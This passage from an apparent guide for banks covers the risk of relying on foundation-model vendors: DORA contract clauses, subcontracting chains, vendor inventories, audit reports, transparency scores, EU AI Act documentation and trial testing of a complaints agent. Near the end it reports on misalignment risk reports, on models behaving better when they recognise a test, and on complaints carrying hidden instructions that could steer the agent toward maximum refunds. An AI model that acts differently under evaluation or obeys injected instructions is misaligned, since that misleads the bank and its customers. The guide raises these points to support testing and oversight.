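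| Full description of the service, and whether the supplier may subcontract critical parts | Settles what the bank has bought and who may do the work | Every ICT contract |
| Countries or regions where the supplier works and keeps data, with advance notice of a move | Tells the bank which governments and courts could affect the service | Every ICT contract |
| Protection of data | Keeps customer data available, genuine, intact and confidential | Every ICT contract |
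| Access to data and its return if the supplier fails or the contract ends | Lets the bank recover its records | Every ICT contract |
| Service levels | Gives the bank a standard to hold the supplier to | Every ICT contract |
| Help with ICT incidents, free or at a price set beforehand | Stops the supplier from naming its price in an emergency | Every ICT contract |
| Cooperation with the bank's authorities | Lets supervisors get answers from the supplier | Every ICT contract |
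| Termination rights and minimum notice | Lets the bank leave, and limits sudden departures by the supplier | Every ICT contract |
| Conditions for joining the bank's security training | Prepares the supplier's staff to follow the bank's procedures | Every ICT contract |
| Precise performance targets | Lets the bank detect poor service and get it corrected | Critical or important functions |
| Notice of developments that could materially affect the service | Gives the bank time to react | Critical or important functions |
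| Tested contingency plans and suitable security | Keeps the service running safely when something breaks | Critical or important functions |
| Cooperation in simulated attacks on the bank's live systems | Shows whether real attackers could get in through the supplier | Critical or important functions |
| Ongoing monitoring, with access, inspection and audit | Lets the bank and its supervisors check for themselves | Critical or important functions |
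| Exit terms with a transition period | Keeps the service going while the bank moves elsewhere | Critical or important functions |

Most of these clauses work about as well for a foundation model as for a data center. The location clause takes some care because a cloud platform may send each request to whichever region has spare capacity, and the contract then has to name every region it might use. Only firms that supervisors select must carry out the simulated attacks mentioned in the table, normally at least every three years.

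The clause in Article 30 that deserves the most attention from buyers of AI calls for "precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets". Suppliers will usually offer figures for uptime and response speed, and BaFin notes that service levels for AI typically cover delay and computing capacity, but the article doesn't limit the targets to these measures. The example bank could ask the software company to agree that staff will review 500 closed complaints each month and that no more than five may contain a serious error. The company might refuse because it doesn't control the underlying model, but it chose that model and is selling the result.

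Article 30 also requires both sides to consider standard clauses that public authorities have developed for particular services. These could save a small bank some legal fees and give it a neutral text to propose to a supplier that would otherwise insist on its own.

### When the model provider is a subcontractor

In DORA's terms, the example bank's software company is the ICT supplier, and the cloud platform and the model provider are subcontractors. A bank that buys model access directly from a cloud platform has to check whose terms it is accepting. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic is a direct supplier of its Claude models. AWS is the supplier for Qwen, and Alibaba may not be a subcontractor if it only published the weights.

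*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (European Commission, 2025), which supplements DORA, sets detailed rules for subcontracting chains. The rules took effect on July 22, 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025), and apply only where the service supports a critical or important function. For an assistant that drafts meeting notes, a bank needs only the clauses that DORA requires in every ICT contract.

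| Company | Where its duties come from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | DORA and the 2025 rules | Decide whether to allow subcontracting, check ten conditions before signing, repeat part of the check periodically, respond to changes |
| The software company | Its contract with the bank | Answer for its subcontractors' work, monitor them, keep the service going if one fails, give notice of changes |
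| The cloud platform and the model provider | Their contracts with the software company or with each other | Meet service and security levels, grant the bank and its supervisors the same audit rights |

Article 3 of the 2025 rules lists the ten conditions, half of which concern the supply chain. The software company must be able to select and assess subcontractors and tell the bank about all the relevant ones, and it must have the staff and money to monitor them. Its contracts with them must let the bank meet its legal duties, and each subcontractor must grant the bank and the authorities the same rights of access and inspection as the software company does.

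The other conditions apply to the bank, which needs enough expertise of its own to monitor the subcontracted service. It must also have assessed what would happen if a subcontractor failed, the risks of the subcontractor's location, the concentration of its suppliers, and any obstacles to an audit. The bank must repeat these assessments periodically and take geopolitical risk into account. The suspension of Fable 5 is an example of that risk, since a US government order cut off European customers too.

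Under Recital 2 of the rules, banks should focus on subcontractors that "effectively underpin" the service, meaning those whose disruption would impair its security or continuity. The model provider clearly meets this test, while the company that prints the software vendor's invoices does not. The EU rules reach further down the chain than the US trade groups would like, but they leave much of the regular monitoring to the direct supplier. An earlier draft was apparently more demanding. The Commission rejected it in January 2025 because an article on monitoring the subcontracting chain went beyond what DORA authorized, according to Bauer Group's compliance notes, *RTS (EU) 2025/532*.

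Under one of the terms that Article 4 requires, the supplier must ensure that the service continues even if a subcontractor fails to meet its obligations. This could be expensive for software companies. For the complaints agent, the obvious way to comply is to keep a second model from another provider tested and ready. A vendor that has built its whole product around one model may sign the clause without being able to honor it, so the bank should ask to see the switch work before relying on the clause.

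Article 5 requires the software company to tell the bank about any planned material change to its subcontracting in time for the bank to assess the risks. The contract must set a reasonable notice period, and the company can go ahead only once the bank has approved the change or let the period pass without objecting. If the company goes ahead despite an objection, the bank may have the right to terminate the contract.

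Replacing Anthropic with OpenAI would surely be a material change. Moving from one Anthropic model to the next is less clear, because the subcontractor and its contract stay the same and Article 5 doesn't define "material". For the bank, a new version can matter more than a new company. The simplest solution is to write into the contract that a change of model version counts as material.

The notice periods also have to be compatible. If the model vendor gives only 45 days' notice before retiring a model, and the example bank's contract gives it 30 days to review a change, the software company has 15 days to choose a successor, test it and notify the bank. Unless the company starts looking before the notice arrives, the bank will be reviewing a model that nobody has tested properly.

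The rules bind the bank but not the model provider, which is the weakest part of this arrangement. The bank has to persuade the software company, which then has to persuade a provider many times its size to accept audits by a bank it has no direct contract with. If the provider refuses, then on a strict reading the bank can't sign, because it may do so only if all ten conditions hold. Under Article 1 of the rules, firms must consider their size and the complexity of the service, which might make a supervisor less strict but doesn't remove any condition. The bank could choose a vendor whose model provider accepts such terms, or contract with the provider directly. It could also limit the agent to drafting replies for staff, so that complaint handling no longer depends on it.

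European Commission rules require firms to make the necessary changes to older contracts as soon as possible and to document their timetable for doing so.

### The EBA's guidelines for other services

In September 2026, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision across the EU, published final guidelines on third-party risk that replace its 2019 guidelines on outsourcing. The new guidelines almost certainly cover only non-ICT services. *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes them that way. The EBA (2025) also described the subject as services "non-ICT related" when it opened its consultation on the draft, and DORA already governs ICT services. Ncontracts' *September 2026 Vendor Management News* (2026), a software vendor's newsletter, reports instead that the guidelines cover both.

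A bank that relied on the new guidelines alone for its AI vendors could miss contract clauses that DORA makes compulsory. Such guidelines also have less legal force than a regulation. Firms must make every effort to comply with them, but they are not law.

It can be hard to tell which rules apply. Linklaters, another law firm, noted that the draft gave customer services as an example of a non-ICT service. If the example bank hired a call center to answer complaints by phone, the EBA's guidelines would probably apply. The bank instead bought software to answer them, so DORA applies. But if the call center gradually handed half its calls to an AI agent, the bank's contract would still be for customer service, while much of what it received would be a digital service running on a foundation model.

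PayTechLaw's *From Outsourcing to Third Party Arrangements*, a commentary on the draft, calls the separation of ICT from non-ICT services practically unmanageable, because suppliers now deliver most services digitally and banks alone are responsible for classifying them correctly. It adds that the draft's own list of non-ICT services consists almost entirely of hybrids. The criticism is fair, and AI will add more hybrids. When in doubt about a service that depends on a model, a bank is safer using DORA's clauses, because omitting them when they are required leaves it with an unlawful contract, while including them unnecessarily only makes the negotiation harder. The bank should also ask suppliers of ordinary services, such as its call center, to tell it when they start using AI for its work.

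## Finding and ranking dependence on model providers

A bank can't apply DORA's clauses or the US guidance to a model unless it knows it is using one, and most financial firms have only partial knowledge of which vendors use AI. Ncontracts, which sells vendor management software, received 173 responses from financial services professionals between November 2025 and January 2026 for its survey *The State of Third-Party Risk Management 2026* (2026). When asked whether their firms knew which vendors "use AI or machine learning within their products or services", 72% of respondents were only partially aware, and 16% had not assessed it. Ncontracts gives 9% instead of 16% elsewhere, so that figure is uncertain, but with either figure fewer than a fifth of respondents can have been fully aware.

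The real position is probably worse than the answers suggest. "Machine learning" includes the statistical fraud models that banks have bought for decades, so a respondent could know about those but not that the call center's software now runs on a foundation model. The question also didn't cover whose model it was, and nobody checked the answers against the firms' vendor lists.

### The example bank's agent

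The example bank used to employ 50 people who each handled 800 complaints a month, or 40,000 in total. An agent now sorts complaints, drafts replies and grants refunds of up to $100 without anyone's approval. Eight of the 50 people remain as reviewers, who decide larger refunds and check some of the agent's other work.

If the agent stopped and the eight reviewers went back to answering complaints themselves, they could handle 6,400 a month, or 16% of the total. The backlog would grow by about 1,100 complaints a day. An outage as long as the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 would leave about 21,000 people waiting.

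### Listing the models and the work that relies on them

The bank should start with its direct contracts with model providers and cloud platforms. The procurement department's files won't show all of them, because a team that already has a cloud account can often start using a model without signing anything new. The monthly cloud bill may therefore be a better source than the contract. Expense claims will show subscriptions that teams bought by card. The list should also include free chatbots that staff use for work.

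Software products with a model inside them come next. Ncontracts warns that a bank's core processor, customer database or fraud detection system could be running AI today without triggering a review, so the bank has to ask its vendors. Just over half of the firms in the survey manage 300 or more vendors, and 63% have only one or two full-time employees to do it. If it took two hours to question each vendor, chase the reply and record it, 300 vendors would take one person 15 weeks.

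A more manageable approach is to send every vendor one short question and save the detailed ones for vendors that support important work. In the survey, 43% of firms classed no more than 5% of their vendors as critical, which would be at most 15 out of 300. The short question could ask whether any feature of the product, including features that are switched off, can send the bank's data to a model, and who developed that model. This would be better than asking "Do you use AI?", to which nearly every software company will say yes.

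For each product that uses a foundation model, the bank records the model provider, the model and its version, the cloud host and the region where the model runs. It should also find out whether the version is fixed, because some products switch to the newest one automatically. A product may use more than one model. The example bank's vendor might use a small, cheap model to sort complaints and a larger one to write replies, or keep a backup model.

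Some vendors will refuse to name their model provider or version. Banks can face legal hurdles even when they ask to see a vendor's contracts with its own suppliers, according to the Consumer Bankers Association and its partners. But this step requires only the suppliers' names. Many software companies already publish a list of subprocessors, which usually names the model provider but not the version. A US bank can also cite the 2023 guidance, in which the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC suggest reviewing how a supplier keeps inventories of its own technology and contractors. A software company that can't name the model version it is running probably isn't testing new versions.

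Finally, the bank asks the managers who use each product what work would stop or go wrong without it, and sorts the list by model provider. The bank might find the same model behind its complaints agent, its meeting summarizer and its coding assistant. It bought these from three vendors, but withdrawing that model would affect all three products.

Ncontracts reported in September 2026 that New York's financial regulator had sent a letter telling every firm it licenses to look for this kind of overlap, where several critical operations depend on one outside provider. The letter explains how examiners interpret an existing duty and adds no new ones. Examiners keep finding outdated inventories and risk assessments that omit outside providers and cloud services.

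### DORA's register of information

EU financial firms must keep a list of this kind by law. Article 28(3) of DORA requires a register of information on all contracts for ICT services, for each firm and for the group it belongs to. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the templates, which are linked tables covering contracts, suppliers, functions and supply chains.

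Each company in the supply chain table has a rank showing how far it is from the bank. The direct supplier is always rank 1, its subcontractors are rank 2, and so on. The Commission gives the example of a firm that buys two services, A and B, from supplier X. X uses a subcontractor, Y, for service B only. The chain for A contains only X, while the chain for B contains X at rank 1 and Y at rank 2.

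For the complaints agent, the software company is rank 1 and the cloud platform is rank 2. The model provider's rank depends on who signs a contract with it. If the software company accepts the provider's own terms, as Claude customers do on Amazon Bedrock, the provider is also rank 2. If the cloud platform buys the model and resells it under its own terms, the provider is rank 3. If the bank's US parent ran the agent as an internal service for its Irish subsidiary, the parent would probably take rank 1 and the others would each move down one rank.

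The register is an incomplete record of a firm's dependence on AI. Outside such group arrangements, a firm has to list subcontractors only where they underpin a service that supports a critical or important function. The example bank's register would therefore show the model provider behind the complaints agent but could leave out the same provider behind the meeting tool. None of the register's 19 types of ICT service is specific to AI models, so two banks could easily file the same model under different types.

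Firms may add their own information to the register in any format they choose, so the example bank could keep everything it needs to know about the agent in one place.

| Item | Example bank's entry | Field in DORA's templates? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct supplier | Software company, rank 1 | Yes |
| Cloud host | Cloud platform, rank 2 | Yes, for critical or important functions |
| Model provider | Rank 2, under the provider's own terms | Yes, for critical or important functions |
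| Model | Name, version and whether it updates automatically | No |
| Location | Countries and cloud regions | Countries only |
| Function | Complaint handling, critical or important | Yes |
| Target time for recovery | 48 hours | Yes |
| What the agent may do without approval | Close cases and refund up to $100 | No |

The templates also require an identification code for each company. For a company outside the EU, this must be a legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank must make sure, through its direct supplier, that the listed subcontractors have codes too. Collecting the codes is tedious, but they make it much easier to spot the same model provider when vendors write its name differently.

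EU authorities use the registers when they decide which suppliers to designate as critical providers. If banks use a provider's models mostly through tools they consider unimportant, the authorities will see only part of how much banks rely on that provider.

### How to rank the uses

A bank should first judge how important the function is, and the definitions in the US guidance and DORA are a reasonable way to do this. It should then consider how quickly harm appears, how hard the supplier would be to replace and what the system may do without approval.

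A model can cause harm at very different speeds depending on whether it stops or makes mistakes. When the example bank's agent stops, staff notice within minutes, but customers suffer little until the backlog has grown for a few days. When it wrongly rejects a complaint, the customer loses out at once and the bank may not find out for weeks. DORA's templates handle outages well. They include a target recovery time for each function and a four-step scale of reliance, from "not significant" to "full reliance", where a disruption would immediately and severely interrupt the function for a long period. The scale covers disruption, so the bank needs its own estimate of how long a run of bad decisions could go unnoticed.

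The templates grade how easily a supplier can be replaced on a four-level scale, from easily substitutable to not substitutable, and list two possible reasons for difficulty, either a lack of real alternatives or the trouble of moving data and work. In the bank example, the model provider may be fairly easy to replace if the software company has already tested a second model. The software company is harder to replace because its product is connected to the bank's accounts and records. Going back to the old way of working would be harder still, since 42 of the 50 people have left. The substitutability field seems to apply mainly to direct suppliers, so the bank should add its own assessment of the model provider.

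For agents, the level of authority matters a great deal:

- **Read.** The agent can see customer data, so the main dangers are leaks and bad advice to staff.
- **Draft.** A person can catch an error before it reaches a customer, provided that they really read the draft.
- **Change records.** A mistake can spread to other systems before anyone sees it. For example, if the agent wrongly marks a complaint as resolved, nobody may look at it again.
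- **Move money.** The loss is immediate, and the bank may not get the money back.

A refund limit caps the cost of each mistake but not the number of mistakes. Suppose a new model version starts granting refunds on an extra 5% of complaints that don't deserve them, at an average of $60. Those 2,000 bad refunds a month would cost the bank $120,000, even though each is under the $100 limit.

A ranking should start from the importance of the function and rise if any of the other three factors is severe. This is better than scoring each factor from 1 to 4 and taking the average, which can hide the one factor that matters. For example, a tool that supports unimportant work, causes harm slowly and is easy to replace, but can move money, would score 1, 1, 1 and 4, for a low average of 1.75.

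The same model can rank low in one use and high in another, even if the version and cloud region are identical. It ranks low in the meeting tool because the people who attended can correct the summary and could take their own notes if the tool failed. It would rank somewhere in the middle if it drafted complaint replies for 50 staff to edit, and it ranks at the top in the complaints agent. According to Ncontracts, state bank supervisors' worksheet for examiners also rates each use of AI separately.

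Under the 2023 guidance, a bank can either assign a risk level to each supplier or identify its critical activities and then the suppliers that support them. The second method suits foundation models better because one provider can support many activities of very different importance. But the bank should base how closely it follows a provider's announcements on its highest-ranked use of that provider.

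### The agent under three sets of rules

The example bank's agent ranks high under all three sets of rules, but for different reasons.

| | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank rates | The activity, or the supplier behind it | The supplier relationship | The function |
| Rating | Critical | Higher-risk | Critical or important |
| Main reason | Significant effect on customers | An outage could make the bank miss legal deadlines | Failure would materially impair compliance with the law |
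| Rating with a tested fallback | Still critical | Possibly lower | Still critical or important |

The rules differ in the last row. Suppose the bank signs a standby agreement with a call center and shows in a test that the center can take over all the complaints within two days. Losing the software company would then not make the bank miss its deadlines. Under the higher-risk test, as Morrison Foerster describes it, the bank could reasonably argue that the relationship was no longer in the top category.

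DORA requires the bank to consider what would happen if complaint handling itself failed, and a standby call center doesn't make complaint handling less important. The fallback would improve the bank's answers on reliance and substitutability, but the stricter contract clauses would still apply. The result is similar under the 2023 guidance, because the agent would still affect thousands of customers a month.

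DORA's approach seems better for agents, because a standby call center helps only after someone has noticed a problem. The proposal still has some value because it rewards banks for building a fallback. A bank that has one can reasonably put less effort into reviewing the supplier's finances and disaster planning, but it should check the agent's decisions just as closely.

### How the list goes wrong

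A software update can add AI to a product that had none when the bank approved it, and the renewal invoice may not change. An update can also add a new model provider, as happened with Anthropic in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ncontracts points out that vendor reviews tied to the calendar or the renewal date miss dependences that deepen after the purchase. In *Banks urged to track vendor AI use, before it’s too late*, the risk manager Jeannie Pumphrey warns that banks could be caught unawares if they don't watch where their vendors are heading with AI. The IT administrators who read the release notes and control the settings are usually best placed to notice these changes, so the bank should make someone responsible for reporting new AI features to the team that keeps the list.

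Firms seem to be paying more attention to their vendors' use of AI. In the Ncontracts survey, the share that collects documents from vendors about it rose from 36% to 51% in a year, and the share that doesn't monitor it at all fell from 25% to 20%. But 43% said their biggest challenge was getting timely, accurate documents from vendors.

Staff accounts are harder to find, because there may be no purchase to trace. Suppose the example bank's eight reviewers are overworked and start pasting complaints into their own chatbot accounts for quick summaries. Customer data is now going to a company that isn't on any list. The reviewers are also the bank's main check on the agent, and if their chatbot runs on the same model as the agent, it may well misread the same complaints in the same way. The bank can find some of this use in network logs. It will probably find more by asking staff and promising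 not to punish honest answers. Providing an approved tool gives staff a reason to stop using their own accounts.

An organization can list every dependence and still rank some of them wrongly. Ncontracts reported in September 2026 that 18% of credit unions rate AI model risk as a critical or high threat, compared with 62% of national banks. It suggests that part of the reason is an assumption that the vendor supplying the model is managing the risk.

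The most common fault is probably a list that includes only direct suppliers. The example bank's entry might read "complaints software" next to the software company's name, with no mention of a model. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, a bank with a list like that would have had to phone its vendors on a Friday night to find out whether it was affected. A bank can test its list by picking a model and timing how long staff take to name every function that relies on it. An hour is a good result, but a week is too slow for an emergency.

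## What a deployer can learn about a model before signing

Once a bank has ranked its uses of foundation models, it has to judge the companies behind the important ones, preferably before it signs. For the complaints agent, those are the software company and the model provider. Both can offer audit reports, certificates and financial accounts, and answer the bank's questions. The provider also publishes documents about the model itself. The bank can learn a good deal from this material about how the companies protect their servers and something about how the model performs on general tests, but almost nothing about how often the agent would mishandle complaints from the bank's customers.

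### SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates

An auditor writes a SOC 2 report using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the supplier decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges only the design of the supplier's controls on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether staff followed the controls over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the exceptions. A bank should ask for a Type 2 report and read the exceptions first.

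The auditor examines only what the supplier puts in scope, and suppliers commonly exclude, or "carve out," the companies they rely on. The example bank's software company will probably carve out the cloud platform and the model provider. Its report could then show no problems yet contain no evidence about the company that runs the model.

For processing integrity, the auditor checks whether the system meets the supplier's own stated objectives, which may not cover a model's mistakes. If the supplier has promised only to process every complaint within a minute, wrongly rejecting a complaint within that time may not count as an exception.

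Suppliers usually share SOC 2 reports with customers and serious prospects who sign a confidentiality agreement. The example bank is neither a customer nor a prospect of the model provider, so the provider may refuse its request. The bank can then ask the software company, which is a customer, to read the provider's report and confirm its scope, dates and any exceptions that affect the agent. The dates matter because a report covering January to June leaves five months uncovered if the bank signs in December. The supplier may offer a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since the report period ended, but no auditor has checked the letter.

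ISO certificates are easier to get and contain much less. A company earns an ISO 27001 certificate by showing an outside certification body that it has a working system for managing information security. ISO 42001, published in 2023, is the equivalent for AI and requires a company to set policies, assign responsibilities and assess the risks and effects of its AI systems. Certificates normally last three years, with a lighter check each year. The bank should read the scope line, since a certificate may cover only one product or office. For ISO 27001 it should also ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists which controls the company has adopted and which it has left out.

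An ISO 42001 certification body assesses how a developer manages AI and doesn't measure how well any model works. The certificate is still worth asking for, because a developer that can't get it probably has nobody in charge of AI risk.

### Accounts and questionnaires

Listed companies publish their accounts, while private ones usually share theirs only under a confidentiality agreement, if at all. Anthropic filed its registration statement for a stock market listing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026) and went public the next month. Its customers can now read regular accounts and a list of the risks the company sees in its business, and investors can sue if these are materially misleading. Accounts are less useful for judging a model that a very large company sells alongside many other products. Google's accounts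 can reassure a bank that the company will survive, but Google could still withdraw a particular model.

For the complaints agent, the software company is the more likely of the two to run out of money. If it has $12 million in cash and loses $1 million a month, it has a year to raise more or break even. The bank should also ask what share of the company's revenue goes to model access, because a price rise could seriously hurt a company that spends half its revenue that way.

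Questionnaires can cover whatever the other documents leave out, but the answers are the vendor's own and usually nobody verifies them. Large vendors tend to refer customers to published documents or a standard industry form, while smaller ones will usually answer a bank's own questions. The bank should request the results of the last test the vendor ran before changing models, even if the vendor turns out to have none, rather than ask whether it tests new versions. A written answer is worth more if the contract makes the vendor responsible for its accuracy.

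### System cards and the Transparency Index

When a provider releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, also called a model card, that describes what the model can do, how the provider tested it and what safeguards it added. These cards and the other documents that providers publish vary a great deal in what they include.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. Companies earned one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfied. Of the indicators, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six. Two people scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then reply, and their scores rose by an average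 of 9.71 points.

The average final score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, and all three sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35. xAI and Midjourney had the lowest score, 14.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a sharp fall in the average score, which had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Some of the fall comes from changes in method. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several others became stricter. The index also added four companies, all of which scored below the average. Of the companies contacted, 30% agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

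For a deployer, the individual items are more useful than the totals:

| What a deployer might want to know | What the 13 companies disclosed |
|---|---|
| The size, makeup and availability of the training data | 15% of the available points on average; eight companies scored nothing |
| What the model consists of and which other models it derives from | Six companies, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, scored nothing |
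| How much the model is used, where and for what | 25% of the available points on average |
| Whether outsiders could repeat the capability tests | Two companies published the code and prompts |
| Whether the test questions were in the training data | No company |
| What changed in each release | All 13 published a change log |
| How the company names and retires versions | Seven companies published a protocol |

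The row on test questions matters because a model may have memorized the answers to questions in its training data, and a high score would then give a buyer little information. US authorities publish a large database of consumer complaints about financial companies, which a developer could easily have included in its training data. The example bank's own complaint files are private, so they make a fairer test.

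Vendors' disclosure of how they handle customers' data is also patchy. Wan and colleagues found that several companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, did not explain in their privacy policies whether or how they remove a user's data from their training data on request. Terms for business customers often differ from those for consumers, so the bank should ask which apply to it.

The Index measures disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its models misread fewer complaints than Anthropic's. It also covers each company's flagship as of May 2025, and providers have since replaced most of those models. It is still useful in a negotiation, because when a provider says that nobody in the industry discloses something, a buyer can often cite IBM as a counterexample.

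A small vendor management team might use an AI agent to search for public disclosures, as the researchers did. On average, their agent found additional information on 13 indicators per company and missed information that people had found on eight. It was best at finding information scattered across many web pages and weaker when it had to read a long document closely. It also returned irrelevant results, so someone still had to check its work.

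### Risk reports and outside evaluators

Some providers also publish risk reports on the worst things their models might do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers misalignment (models acting on aims their developers didn't intend), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It doesn't give a bank error rates for handling refunds. Much of the misalignment section concerns Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which no bank could buy. Anthropic also considers a catastrophe less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from its own use of them.

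Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that this may happen more often than it believes. A model that behaves better during tests could pass a bank's trial and then do worse with real customers.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed during Anthropic's check.

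The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

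A bank reading only the public report would therefore have judged that monitoring too favorably. It shouldn't assume that the information a provider withholds is neutral. Reassurance based on a model's limited abilities also weakens as models improve, and the example bank's software company might move to a more capable model within months.

METR got much more access for its next assessment, but Anthropic also removed more before publication. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help rival developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR again agreed that catastrophic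 risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside AI companies. A buyer can ask any provider which outsiders have evaluated its models, what they saw and whether the company could veto their findings. In Wan and colleagues' Index, only five of the 13 companies named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks.

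Relying on evaluators resembles relying on a SOC 2 auditor, who also sees confidential records and gives customers a conclusion. But accountants follow professional standards developed over decades. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators working inside an AI company should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. A bank that takes Accenture's advice on buying AI should ask how the firm separates that advice from its evaluation work.

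In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and METR will publish its results. A bank could reasonably give more weight to evaluations on those terms than to a review of a single document, but they will cover catastrophic risk rather than complaints.

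### What the EU AI Act entitles a buyer to

The EU AI Act gives some buyers a right to documents about a model. Article 53 applies to companies that place "general-purpose AI models", the Act's term for foundation models, on the EU market. These companies must keep a technical file for the authorities, give documentation to "downstream providers", adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

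A downstream provider is a company that builds a model into an AI system and sells that system, or puts it into service, under its own name. The software company in the bank example is a downstream provider, so it has a right to the documentation. The bank only uses the finished product, which makes it a "deployer" under the Act, and Article 53 does not give deployers that right.

If the bank instead built its own complaints agent on a provider's API, it would become a downstream provider even without selling the agent, because the Act also covers systems put into service for one's own use. The right to documentation extends to companies that intend to integrate a model, so the bank could request the documentation while it was still choosing a model.

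Annex XII of the Act sets out the minimum that downstream providers must receive:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy, the license, the release date and how the company distributes the model
- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions needed to integrate the model
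- the type and origin of the training data, and how the company selected it

The documentation must also give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, although the model provider may protect its trade secrets. The model provider must include its own evaluation results in the file for the authorities, but Annex XII doesn't list them. So the software company could receive everything on the list and still not know how often the model misreads a complaint.

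A provider can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as one way to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. The Code's transparency chapter includes a standard form that marks which items go to the authorities and which also go to downstream providers. Signatories must publish contact details for requests and should normally answer a downstream provider's request for further information within 14 days. Wan and colleagues report that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed in full by late 2025, and xAI in part. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed, but Article 53 of the Act still applies to the models they place on the EU market.

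These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Few hosted models that old will still be running by then, but a bank may well still be using older downloaded weights, such as Llama 4 or DeepSeek-R1. An exemption for free and open-source models may also matter to that bank. Their developers don't have to supply the technical file or the downstream documentation unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk, but they still need a copyright policy and a public training summary.

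The example bank can ask the software company to share the provider's documentation. If confidentiality prevents that, the company can at least confirm that it has the documentation and summarize the limitations. It is a bad sign if the company has never asked for the documentation, since it was entitled to it. Anyone can read the public training summary, including a US bank with no EU business. The summary may help with questions about copyright, but it won't show whether the model can handle a disputed card payment.

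### Testing the agent on the bank's own complaints

None of these documents shows how often the agent will treat a customer wrongly, which is the most important question. The model provider can't answer it either, because the agent's behavior also depends on the software company's instructions, the tools it connects to the model and the bank's own refund policy. But the bank can find out much of the answer itself, because it has thousands of closed complaints and people who know how to judge them.

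A bank buying an agent to handle customer complaints should ask for a trial of that same agent, with the same model version and settings. Before sending real complaints, the bank needs an agreement on how the vendor will handle the data, and it should remove names and account numbers. It could then choose 400 closed complaints, half at random and half from difficult kinds, such as suspected fraud, a customer's death or a threat to sue. The random half shows how the agent does on ordinary work, and the difficult half shows where it fails. The bank should report the two results separately, because the sample contains a larger share of difficult complaints than the bank would normally receive.

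Two experienced complaint handlers should decide each case on their own before they see the agent's answer. At ten minutes a case, this takes about 133 hours in total, or a bit over three weeks of one person's time. The rate at which the handlers agree with each other also gives the bank a fair standard for the agent. If they agree on 92% of the random cases and the agent agrees with each of them on about 90%, the agent is nearly as consistent as the staff, but a bank that expected 100% would have rejected it.

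The bank should then sort the disagreements by harm. An overgenerous refund costs the bank at most $100, while wrongly rejecting a fraud claim could break the law. The bank should also test complaints that contain hidden instructions, such as a line telling the agent to approve the maximum refund. Language models sometimes follow instructions in text they were only supposed to read, and customers will try to exploit this.

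Models may behave differently when a case looks like a test, so the cases should resemble live work as closely as possible. A paid pilot comes even closer to live work. For a few weeks, the agent proposes a decision on each new complaint, and staff decide without seeing the proposal. Many vendors will agree to a pilot in the hope of a sale, and asking for one is a better use of the bank's limited bargaining power than demanding training data.

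The bank will have to repeat the test when the model changes. Testing also can't show where the data goes, whether the vendor is solvent, or whether the developer trained the model on material it had no right to use. The bank still needs the documents to answer those questions, and it should record the gap where it can't get them, as the 2023 guidance suggests.

### Questions to ask

| Question | Answer usually obtained | Substitute when there is none |
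|---|---|---|
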